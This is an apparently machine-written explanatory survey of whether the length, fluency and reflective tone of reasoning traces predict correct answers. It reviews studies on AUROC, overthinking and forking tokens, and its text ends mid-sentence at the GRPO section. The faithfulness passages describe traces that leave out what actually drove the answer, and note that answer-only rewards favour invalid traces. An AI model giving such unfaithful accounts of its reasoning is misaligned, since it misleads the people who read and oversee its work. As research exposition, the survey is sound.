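# Length, fluency and reflective tone in AI reasoning traces as signals of correct answers

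## What would make a surface feature a signal of correctness?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) made such models famous, but OpenAI kept the traces private. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with traces that anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) credits that openness with making systematic study of the traces possible. Some products still show users only a summary of the trace.

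Readers who cannot check an answer directly often judge it by the trace's surface features, which are properties of the text that they can observe without checking whether the content is true. These features include length, which researchers count in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), fluency, and reflective tone, meaning phrases such as "wait", "maybe" or "let me check" that sound like self-checking or doubt. A long, fluent, self-questioning trace looks like careful work. Whether such traces accompany right answers more often than wrong ones has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on which traces one compares.

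Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. An invented trace might run:

> Okay, I need the arrival time. The train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, so let me add the hours first. 9:40 plus 2 hours is 11:40. Then I add the 35 minutes. The first 20 take me to 12:00, which leaves 15, so the train arrives at 12:15. Wait, let me check that another way. 40 plus 35 is 75 minutes, which is 1 hour and 15 minutes, and 9 plus 2 plus 1 is 12. That gives 12:15 again, so I'm fairly confident. The answer is 12:15.

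A reader can notice the trace's length, fluency and reflective tone without doing any arithmetic. It is roughly 140 tokens long, though the exact count depends on how a model splits words and digits. The prose is grammatical and easy to follow, and "Wait", "let me check" and "fairly confident" make it sound reflective.

Real traces are much longer than the train example. The mathematics examples in the fine-tuning data that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) average about 6,100 tokens. But the order of events in the train example is typical. Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into a definition of the problem, a first pass that breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer, some number of reconsiderations that often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and a final decision.

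### Where the features come from

A model learns fluency in pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token across a huge body of human text and so rewards likely wording. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that valid and invalid conclusions are both by-products of this objective. In their view, better training text does not remove the problem, because good textbooks include flawed solutions to show students what to avoid. In one training corpus they found a demonstration of a "common mistake in applying the demand and supply framework". A model trained on such pages can write a wrong derivation in the same assured prose as a right one.

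Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and Chan and colleagues accept that it is fair to judge a model by correctness after that stage. But this training doesn't make the prose worse when the answer is wrong. If almost every trace is fluent, fluency can do little to distinguish traces with correct answers from the rest.

Length and reflective phrasing come more from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. For R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO and two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for format, chiefly for placing the working text between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the working text. Training therefore made whatever text came before a correct answer more probable,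 including the useful calculation and any padding, detours and verbal habits that accompanied it.

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as this training went on. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the frequency of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different pattern, in which outputs first shrink while the model acquires basic skills and only then lengthen.

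Length could plausibly signal correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass through the network performs a limited depth of computation. A hard problem may need more, and each written step lets the model record a partial result and build on it in the next pass. A longer trace can therefore contain more useful computation, but it can also repeat the same check several times, and token count doesn't distinguish between the two.

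Some of the reflective tone in R1's traces comes from deliberate rewriting. To prepare R1, DeepSeek asked human annotators to rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites from these examples, and people verified the output. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek describes the motive as "primarily product-driven" and concedes that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". A "hmm" in an R1 trace may reflect an annotator's idea of thinking aloud as much as any difficulty in the problem. DeepSeek selected only traces with correct final answers for rewriting, so the model learned the reflective voice from successful attempts, but it may also use that voice when it fails.

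### Correctness, trace validity and faithfulness

A trace can be good in several senses. Correctness depends only on whether the final answer is right, as 12:15 is. A trace is valid if each step follows from what came before it, starting with the question. It is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's answer.

The train question shows that correctness, validity and faithfulness are separate properties. A trace might say that 9:40 plus 2 hours is 11:30, and that 11:30 plus 35 minutes is 12:15. Each step is off by ten minutes, but the errors cancel, so the answer is correct even though the trace is invalid. In a second case, the arithmetic is sound, but the question also mentions that the station board shows 12:15, and the model would have answered 12:05 without that remark. The answer is correct and every step follows, but the trace is unfaithful because it never mentions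 the board, which determined the answer. In a third case, the question lacks the remark, and the model slips to 11:30, adds 35 minutes correctly and answers 12:05. The answer is wrong and the trace is invalid, but it is faithful if the slip really produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual traces, similarly instructs its graders that a trace may be faithful despite flawed steps, or unfaithful despite correct ones.

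Researchers define a valid step in slightly different ways, according to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). Some define it as one that earlier steps entail, and others, mostly in mathematics, as one that contains no error. The survey uses a separate term, groundedness, for whether a step is true to the question. A trace that misreads 9:40 as 9:50 and then adds correctly would fail only on groundedness.

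An invalid step can be hard to spot even when its arithmetic is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic school problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. A step that uses the wrong quantity fails the check, even if that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one and the result is therefore correct. The paper measures correctness and validity but not faithfulness, which its method can't assess. It also points out that training that rewards only final answers favours traces that help produce right answers, whether or not those traces are valid derivations.

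A surface feature could in principle signal correctness, validity or faithfulness. Correctness is the easiest to score because a program can often match the final answer against a key. Scoring validity requires checking every step, and scoring faithfulness requires evidence about what would have changed the answer. A feature that predicts correctness may not predict the other two.

### Putting a number on a signal

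A feature is a signal of correctness if it separates right answers from wrong ones, at least to some degree, so that knowing its value changes the odds that the answer is right. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take length as a warning of error. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one, and a tie counts as half:

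AUROC = P(wrong trace longer) + ½ · P(equal length)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three right answers have traces of 400, 600 and 900 tokens, and two wrong answers have traces of 800 and 1,500. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The 1,500-token trace is longer than all three right ones, and the 800-token trace is longer than two of them. The wrong trace is therefore longer in 5 of 6 pairs, so length scores 0.83 as a sign of a wrong answer. As a sign of a right answer, it scores 1 in 6, or 0.17. A score well below 0.5 is still informative, because it means the feature tends to indicate the opposite outcome.

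AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so the score would stay at 0.83 if the longest trace grew from 1,500 tokens to 15,000. It also doesn't provide a cut-off. A cut-off of 700 tokens flags both wrong answers but also the right one at 900, while a cut-off of 1,000 no longer flags that right answer but misses the wrong one at 800. No cut-off separates all five answers into right and wrong. Because of this kind of overlap, *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, treats length as useful in aggregate but insufficient for judging a single answer.

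The share of long traces that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that a long trace is wrong 83% of the time. In the example, two of the three traces above 700 tokens are wrong. If right answers were ten times as common, with the same three lengths, there would be thirty right answers and two wrong ones. The wrong trace would be longer in 50 of 60 pairs, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the traces above 700 tokens would now include ten right answers and two wrong ones, and someone who distrusted every long trace would be mistaken five times out of six. When a model is usually right, length can have a fairly high AUROC and still flag mostly correct answers.

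### Why the sign depends on the comparison

The example did not specify where its five traces came from. If they answer five different questions, the 0.83 may show only that harder questions lead to both longer traces and more errors.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a score that should be higher for right answers. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine responses are right, and all ten get a score of one. On the second, one response is right, and all ten get a score of zero. Across all twenty responses, the AUROC is 0.9, because the score separates the easier question from the harder one. Within either question, the AUROC is 0.5, because every response has the same score, which therefore can't help in choosing among them.

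The relationship between length and correctness can even reverse when responses to different questions are pooled. Suppose the two questions have the same numbers of right and wrong answers as before. On the easy question, the nine right traces are each 400 tokens long and the one wrong trace is 300. On the hard question, the nine wrong traces are each 1,500 tokens long and the one right trace is 2,000. Across the pooled responses, the wrong trace is longer in 81 of 100 pairs, so length looks like a good warning of error, with a score of 0.81. Within each question, the right traces are always longer, so the score is 0. Only 18 of the 100 pairs compare answers to the same question, so the other 82 largely determine the pooled score.

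A within-question comparison uses only those 18 pairs. It compares several traces for the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the difference, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses it for this reason. When repeated attempts at one question are not available, researchers can instead compare attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, as *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does. Even a within-question comparison does not control for the plan each attempt follows, and the worse plan may also be the longer one. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) therefore pairs traces that carry out the same plan and differ only in how many words they use.

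Comparisons across models also reflect each model's habits. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that "long traces mean different things to different models". If one model writes about 5,000 tokens whatever the question and is right 90% of the time, and another writes about 500 and is right 60% of the time, longer traces will be right more often in a pooled sample. But length won't help a reader tell which of either model's own answers to trust. Differences of this size do occur. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, writes traces of about 3,000 tokens, while reasoning models write 15,000 to 29,000. The growth of R1-Zero's traces during training raises the same problem, because it compares earlier and later versions of a model. The later versions write more and score higher, but this does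 not show that the longer of two traces from the finished model is the better one.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone picking the best of ten answers to one question needs a signal that works within questions. Someone deciding which of a thousand answers to send to a human reviewer can use a signal that works across questions, and information about difficulty helps with that decision because errors are more likely on hard questions.

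The features also overlap. A long trace has more room for "wait" and "maybe" than a short one, so a raw count of reflective phrases partly measures length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) removes the part of the count that length predicts, then scores what remains. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* uses the share of a trace's tokens devoted to reviewing earlier work, rather than their number. Without a correction of this kind, an apparent link between reflective tone and correctness may be due to length.

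## Are longer reasoning traces more often right?

The belief that longer traces are better began with real gains in accuracy. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and their accuracy tends to rise as they write more. In early 2025, a cruder method called s1 achieved a similar effect by appending the word "wait" to a model's text, which made the model keep writing and go back over its earlier steps. Other researchers replaced the fixed word with a learned prompt to continue and reported larger gains. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* recounts this history and also lists results that soon cast doubt on the belief. One group suppressed "wait" and got shorter traces without losing accuracy. Several others found that adding "wait" repeatedly raises accuracy at first but eventually lowers it.

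These gains, like the growth of R1-Zero's traces during training, come from comparing one model or setting with another, so they don't show which of a finished model's traces are more likely to be right. Suppose training raises a model's average trace from 1,000 tokens to 6,000 and its accuracy from 40% to 70%. The trained model could still be right 85% of the time when it writes 3,000 tokens and 55% when it writes 9,000. Most of the evidence on finished models shows this pattern, with shorter traces more often right.

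### Accuracy by length group

The simplest evidence comes from *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, which had four reasoning models attempt each of 150 MATH-500 problems three times. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The paper then sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten groups of 45. The table gives the share of right answers in each group, with the average length in words in brackets. R1-Distill-7B is a small model that learned from R1's output, and the QwQ and Qwen3 models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

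| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% (141) | 84.4% (188) | 84.4% (538) | 93.3% (483) |
| 2 | 91.1% (192) | 71.1% (298) | 84.4% (709) | 100.0% (652) |
| 3 | 93.3% (246) | 91.1% (599) | 80.0% (835) | 88.9% (1,013) |
| 4 | 93.3% (322) | 84.4% (810) | 93.3% (972) | 77.8% (1,674) |
| 5 | 84.4% (403) | 86.7% (1,006) | 80.0% (1,173) | 75.6% (2,043) |
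| 6 | 84.4% (534) | 68.9% (1,265) | 73.3% (1,467) | 75.6% (2,412) |
| 7 | 84.4% (758) | 73.3% (1,570) | 75.6% (1,877) | 71.1% (2,901) |
| 8 | 80.0% (1,359) | 75.6% (2,146) | 66.7% (2,579) | 75.6% (3,887) |
| 9 | 62.2% (2,580) | 51.1% (3,147) | 66.7% (3,613) | 68.9% (4,961) |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% (4,525) | 24.4% (4,727) | 73.3% (7,074) | 84.4% (8,898) |

The paper describes the curves for R1 and its distilled version as an inverted U, with accuracy first rising with length and then falling. The fall is much better supported than the rise. R1 gets 36 of 45 answers right in the shortest group, 42 at its peak and 20 in the longest group. Three attempts at one problem often have similar lengths, so the traces in a group are not all independent, and the rise of six right answers could easily be noise.

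The other two models behave differently. QwQ's accuracy drifts downward, and the paper calls Qwen3 "essentially flat", on the grounds that its longest traces are nearly as accurate as its best ones. That description is generous, since Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering to 84.4% in the last. Still, a reader who distrusted the longest traces would discard mostly right answers from Qwen3 but mostly wrong ones from R1. The paper's explanation is that R1 writes unusually long traces when it has difficulty solving a problem, whereas Qwen3 writes long ones by default.

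Some of R1's fall may come from traces that never finished. The researchers capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, and an attempt that hits the cap may have no final answer to score. R1's longest group averages 4,525 words, and mathematical text can take one and a half or two tokens per word, so some of those traces probably hit the cap. But the ninth group averages only 2,580 words and its accuracy is already down to 62.2%, which cut-offs are unlikely to explain. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, more than an 8,192-token cap should allow, so either the cap did not apply to every model or the word counts include something else. The researchers don't report how many attempts hit the cap, so we can't tell how much it contributed to R1's last drop.

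Difficulty could also explain why longer traces are less often right, since the groups pool all 150 problems and harder problems draw longer traces. A second analysis of R1's traces in the same paper allows a rough check. Of the traces no longer than the median for their difficulty level, 87.6% are right, compared with 79.8% of all traces. This implies that about 72% of the traces above the median are right. Without adjusting for difficulty, the five shorter groups in the table average 88.4% and the five longer ones 71.1%, so adjusting for difficulty level hardly narrows the gap. However, five levels are a coarse measure, and two problems at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty.

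### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing attempts at a single question removes that doubt. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each question ten times and ranked the ten responses by length. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters. One was a distilled version of R1, and the other, DeepScaleR, was trained with extensive reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 is drawn.

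Accuracy still follows an inverted U in this comparison, but it peaks near the short end. The distilled model was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH, where the curve has no rising part, and its second-shortest on GSM8K. For both models on both datasets, the shortest of the ten responses was correct for more than 60% of questions.

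A length cap of about 8,000 tokens complicates this study too. On MATH, wrong responses averaged 6,106 tokens for DeepScaleR and 6,521 for the distilled model, while right ones averaged 2,460 and 2,907. The averages for wrong responses are close enough to the cap to suggest that many reached it, and Su and colleagues name the cap as one possible reason why the longest responses fail. The cap is less of a problem for their training experiment, in which they sampled two responses per question and trained the model to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was right. In tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a serious decline. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, but right ones also became 10% to 25% shorter, so at least that much of their length was unnecessary.

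Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled much more heavily, with 128 responses per problem. They tested DeepScaleR on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on the easier AMC 2023. Accuracy fell as length grew, both across each problem set and within individual problems of varying difficulty. They plot this without giving correlation values, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with what others found.

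Their explanation is that long responses tend to start badly. When they read responses of different lengths to the same problem, the longer ones typically contained an early critical mistake, such as choosing a wrong approach or overanalyzing the problem's assumptions, and further writing rarely repaired it. To test this, they took incorrect responses, kept only the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and had the model continue from there. They then measured how much less accurate these continuations were than fresh attempts, as a relative drop. For example, if fresh attempts are right 60% of the time and continuations 15%, the drop is 75%. The drops grew as the model inherited more of the failed response, and for most incorrect responses the drop was already significant with only the first 20%.

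This test starts only from failed responses, whose openings are more likely than average to be bad. It doesn't measure how often a successful response contains an early mistake that the model later fixed. The finding gets some further support from a training method that Wang and colleagues based on it. They trained models to abandon an unpromising attempt and start over, which raised the rate of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%. Accuracy improved more than under standard reinforcement learning with the same training budget. We would expect this if bad openings were lowering accuracy, because a restart discards them.

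### Abandoned branches

Token count can't distinguish a long solution from a string of approaches that went nowhere. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* separates them with a measure called the Failed-Step Fraction. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, convert each trace into a graph with one node per reasoning step and mark the steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Then

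Failed-Step Fraction = failed steps ÷ all steps

A step counts as "failed" if it belongs to an abandoned attempt, whether or not it contains a mistake. The score is the fraction of steps that failed, so a 20-step trace with five failed steps scores 0.25. A trace can score 0 and still end in a wrong answer if the model never abandons a wrong method.

The study compares this fraction with length and with the share of the trace that reviews earlier work. It covers ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model wrote 16 traces per question for 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

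To control for difficulty, the researchers subtracted the average trace length for each question from the length of each trace. A trace of 10,000 characters counts as +2,000 if the traces for that question average 8,000, but as −5,000 on a harder question where they average 15,000. They treated correctness in the same way and correlated the two sets of differences, leaving out questions that a model always or never got right. A second statistical model, which gives each question its own baseline chance of success, produced matching results. Neither method controls for temperature, the setting that determines how randomly a model picks each token. For most models the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, and temperature could affect both length and accuracy.

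Among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often right for most models on both sets. Traces with less review were also more often right for most models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics. Only the Failed-Step Fraction had a significant relationship with correctness in the same direction for all ten models on both sets. Correct traces had a smaller share of abandoned steps. All three relationships were most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. Results on easier ones were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models were more often right with longer traces.

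The researchers next used each measure to pick one of 64 traces sampled per model for every problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. On the 30 AIME problems, picking the trace with the lowest Failed-Step Fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. It also helped every model on GPQA-Diamond. Picking the shortest trace also helped most models, but by less, and it did not help OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME. The paper presents this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces can only show that a measure predicts correctness.

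Length was the more fragile rule. On 180 further HARP questions, picking Qwen's shortest trace reduced accuracy to zero, as did picking the trace with the least review. The researchers suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data. It isn't clear why that would make the shortest trace wrong every time, but the result shows that "shorter is better" can fail when applied to the very shortest trace in a large sample.

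The editing test comes closer to showing cause. The researchers took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, found the first and last abandoned branches in each, and cut off everything after the branch. They then kept the branch, deleted it, or replaced it with a short summary, and had the model continue from each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

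| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The paper concludes that models do not fully "unsee" a failed attempt after they turn away from it. But all these traces had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting any stretch of them might have helped by moving the model back towards a fresh start. The experiment did not test this by deleting an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned. When a brief summary replaced gpt-oss-120b's first branch, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the content of a failed attempt does harm beyond the length it adds. In the other three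 cases, most of the gain remained with the summary in place.

The ten-model study found little or no link between correctness and how early the first failed step occurs. This seems to conflict with the explanation about bad openings, but the two studies count different things. A failed step in the graph is one that the model abandoned, whereas the early mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe include some that the model never abandons. An early dead end may do little harm if the model leaves it, while an early error that it never abandons can make the answer wrong without raising the Failed-Step Fraction.

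### Reasoning past a right answer

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps writing after it could have answered correctly. Often this only wastes tokens. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* measured the waste by cutting correct traces after successive steps and forcing the model to answer immediately. Across four models and two benchmarks, the models could do without 61% to 93% of their steps on average. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough for the median trace. R1 took 86 steps on one question about the domain of log *x*². It reached the answer in the first step, then used the other 85 to derive the result again in different ways, consider whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, and return to the original answer. The method always keeps at least one step, so it doesn't show how many of these questions the models could have answered without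 a trace.

The same paper gives a proof that training encourages this. It treats a problem as requiring *K* successful steps, where each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the reward depends only on whether the model completes all *K*. A model that stops after *M* attempts has at least a (1 − *p*)^*M* chance of failing, since every attempt might fail. A model that continues until it has *K* successes does better, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra length. No policy with a finite average length is therefore optimal, and in practice only the model's context limit bounds the length. The proof assumes that the model never loses progress. If further reasoning can lead a model to abandon a right answer, continuing can lower its chance of reward.

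Models sometimes reach a right answer partway through a trace but end on a wrong one. To measure how often this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace at every line break and appended a sentence that made the model answer immediately. They define harmful overthinking as cases where some earlier cut yields the right answer but the full trace ends in a wrong one. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 58.3% of attempts and showed harmful overthinking on another 33.3%, which was four-fifths of its wrong answers. On GPQA, harmful overthinking accounted for half of its wrong answers. InternS1, another reasoning model, showed it on 33.3% of AIME attempts and 20.3% of GPQA attempts.

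Stopping Qwen3 at the first correct point would have raised its AIME accuracy to 91.7%, with an average of 30 steps instead of 373. Nobody can do this in practice, because finding that point requires the answer key. The figure also overstates the model's ability, because cutting a trace in hundreds of places gives the model hundreds of chances to guess, and on a four-option question a passing guess will often be right. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common in multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was about twice as common in free-form ones (24% against 11% on tests that combine images and text). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so luck can't account for much there, but the objection still partly applies to GPQA, which is multiple-choice.

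A model that keeps reasoning after reaching a right answer can lose it through a simple mistake. In one example, a model has to work out what would happen in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answers that krill would decrease, then keeps reasoning and switches to herring, although it states in its own explanation that herring would increase. Among 4,842 such losses on the image-and-text tests, calculation errors were not the leading cause for any combination of model and benchmark. Models far more often changed their answer without support or misread the image.

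Simple rules for stopping earlier have not recovered these losses. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a model once its forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This nearly halved the length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. They suggest that stopping early can also prevent the model from correcting a wrong answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, stopping R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same number removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate figure before it does the final calculation. A right answer may appear partway through a trace, but no surface feature reliably distinguishes it from the wrong answers around it.

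### Traces that are too short

On hard questions a model can also stop too soon, which Su and colleagues call underthinking. Among questions that a model got right in all ten attempts, they found that trace length mostly reflected difficulty. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models in the study always solved, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always solved.

Reasoning traces do not always get longer as questions get harder. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, average length was greatest on questions that the model sometimes solved, and lower on those it never did. Comparing the two models gives less clear evidence. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on questions that neither model ever solved and 6,646 on those that only the distilled model failed to solve. The distilled model showed the opposite pattern, averaging 6,500 tokens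 on the questions that neither solved and 5,412 on those that only DeepScaleR failed to solve. Neither of the matching differences on GSM8K was statistically significant.

A short trace on a question the model can't solve looks the same as a short trace on an easy one, so a short trace is weak evidence of a correct answer when the question may be too hard for the model. The experiment did not extend these traces, so it is unclear whether more writing would have led to correct answers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lacked the knowledge to go further. A question with a wrong answer key would also be placed in the never-solved group, and a short trace with sound reasoning would then be counted as underthinking.

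## Why does length carry information about errors?

Wrong answers usually have longer traces than right ones, although models sometimes stop too soon on hard questions. A long trace could therefore serve as a warning of error. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this use. It compares length with verbalized confidence, which is the confidence level a model outputs in words or numbers when prompted for it. Both signals are easy to obtain because they need only one response and no access to the model's internal workings.

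### How well length predicts errors

The study covers four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six derive from Qwen2.5, an Alibaba family of ordinary language models, so Devic and colleagues could compare them with models without reasoning training. Five learned to reason by imitating traces from R1. The sixth, Skywork-OR1, started from one of those five and was then trained further with reinforcement learning.

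Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, science and trivia. One dataset uses census data to ask whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. Devic and colleagues repeated the test with three prompts. The first asked the model to state its confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", the second asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the third asked for five candidate answers with a confidence for each. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all datasets and prompts, with longer traces and lower stated confidence counted as signs of error.

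| Model | Verbalized confidence | Length | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (no reasoning training) | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
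| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

For all six reasoning models, the AUROC of length is within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of verbalized confidence, and for four of them it is slightly higher. Length works about as well when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. For OpenThinker2, its AUROC is 0.735 when the prompt asks only for an answer and 0.738 when the prompt also asks for a confidence score.

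Combining length with stated confidence usually works better than using either alone. Devic and colleagues rescaled both to have the same average and spread within a dataset, then added them. By their count, the sum was the best of the three measures in 110 of 120 combinations of 32B reasoning model, dataset and prompt. The gain over the better single signal averages about three points. Part of this gain may arise because stated confidence is coarse. Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, mostly above 60, so many right and wrong answers have the same confidence score, and length can help separate them. The rescaling needs no answer key, but it needs a batch of responses, so it can't score a single answer.

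Length is a much weaker signal in the two Qwen2.5 models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B's wrong responses average 886 characters and its right ones 755. Skywork-OR1 is about as accurate on these questions, but its wrong responses average 4,601 characters and its right ones 2,666. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training "fundamentally alters" the relationship between length and accuracy.

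*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes how far that conclusion generalises. On MATH-500, length scored an average of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning ones. Two of the non-reasoning models were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so they had received reasoning training. But length scored highest for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which the paper says had no such training. The paper attributes the disagreement to answer format. Across its benchmarks, length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice, the format of most of the datasets Devic and colleagues used.

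Format can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA asks for free-form answers. There, with the prompt that asks for a phrase, length scores 0.61 for Qwen2.5-32B and between 0.75 and 0.85 for the four larger reasoning models. Both sets of results make sense if length is informative wherever responses vary widely in length. Competition mathematics may produce that variation in almost any model, while trivia may produce it only in models that have learned to write long traces.

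Unfinished traces could also inflate the signal, because Devic and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens in their main experiments. However, *U-Space* excludes truncated responses and still reports an average AUROC of 0.686 for length across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. That is only one point below TokUR, an uncertainty measure that needs five extra passes through the model.

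### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues consider three explanations for the signal, and favour one based on the points where a trace could easily have continued differently. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every candidate token v. The entropy is about 0.06 when one candidate has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and about 0.69 when two candidates have 50% each. A forking token is one that tends to appear where entropy is high.

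To find these tokens, Devic and colleagues averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token. For each model and dataset, they took the 50 tokens with the highest averages, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses. Skywork-OR1's highest-entropy tokens across all ten datasets include "perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", but also "Yeah", "People" and "Those".

The number of forking tokens in a trace predicts errors about as well as length does. For OpenThinker2, the count scores 0.738 and length 0.728. For Qwen2.5-32B, both are weak, at 0.586 and 0.595. Counting only the best single word for each dataset, usually "maybe", works nearly as well for OpenThinker2, with an average of 0.724. That figure is optimistic because choosing the best word required knowing which answers were right.

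It is less clear that forking tokens explain why length works, because their count partly measures length, as the count of reflective phrases does. In the reasoning models, the rank correlation between the forking-token count and length is typically above 0.8. Adding length to the count raises OpenThinker2's score by only 0.001. Devic and colleagues also tried a fixed list of six words, which performed about as well as length, but one of them is "or", which is common in any long English text.

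*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests how much hedging and length overlap as signals. A count of hedging expressions scored 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.474 after the paper removed the part that length predicts, so the count added nothing useful to length in that case. The test can't show which causes the other, though. If uncertainty makes a trace longer, removing everything that length predicts also removes much of the effect of uncertainty.

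Average entropy per token is a better test because it doesn't automatically grow with length. In *U-Space*, it scores 0.673 across all traces and 0.658 when comparing only traces of similar length. Wrong answers therefore tend to come with more spread-out probabilities even among traces of similar length. This supports a link between uncertainty and error, but it does not show that forks make wrong traces long.

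### The length bias of GRPO

The signal could instead be a by-product of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives each a reward r, which we can take to be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates an advantage for each response i, using the group's average reward μ and standard deviation σ:

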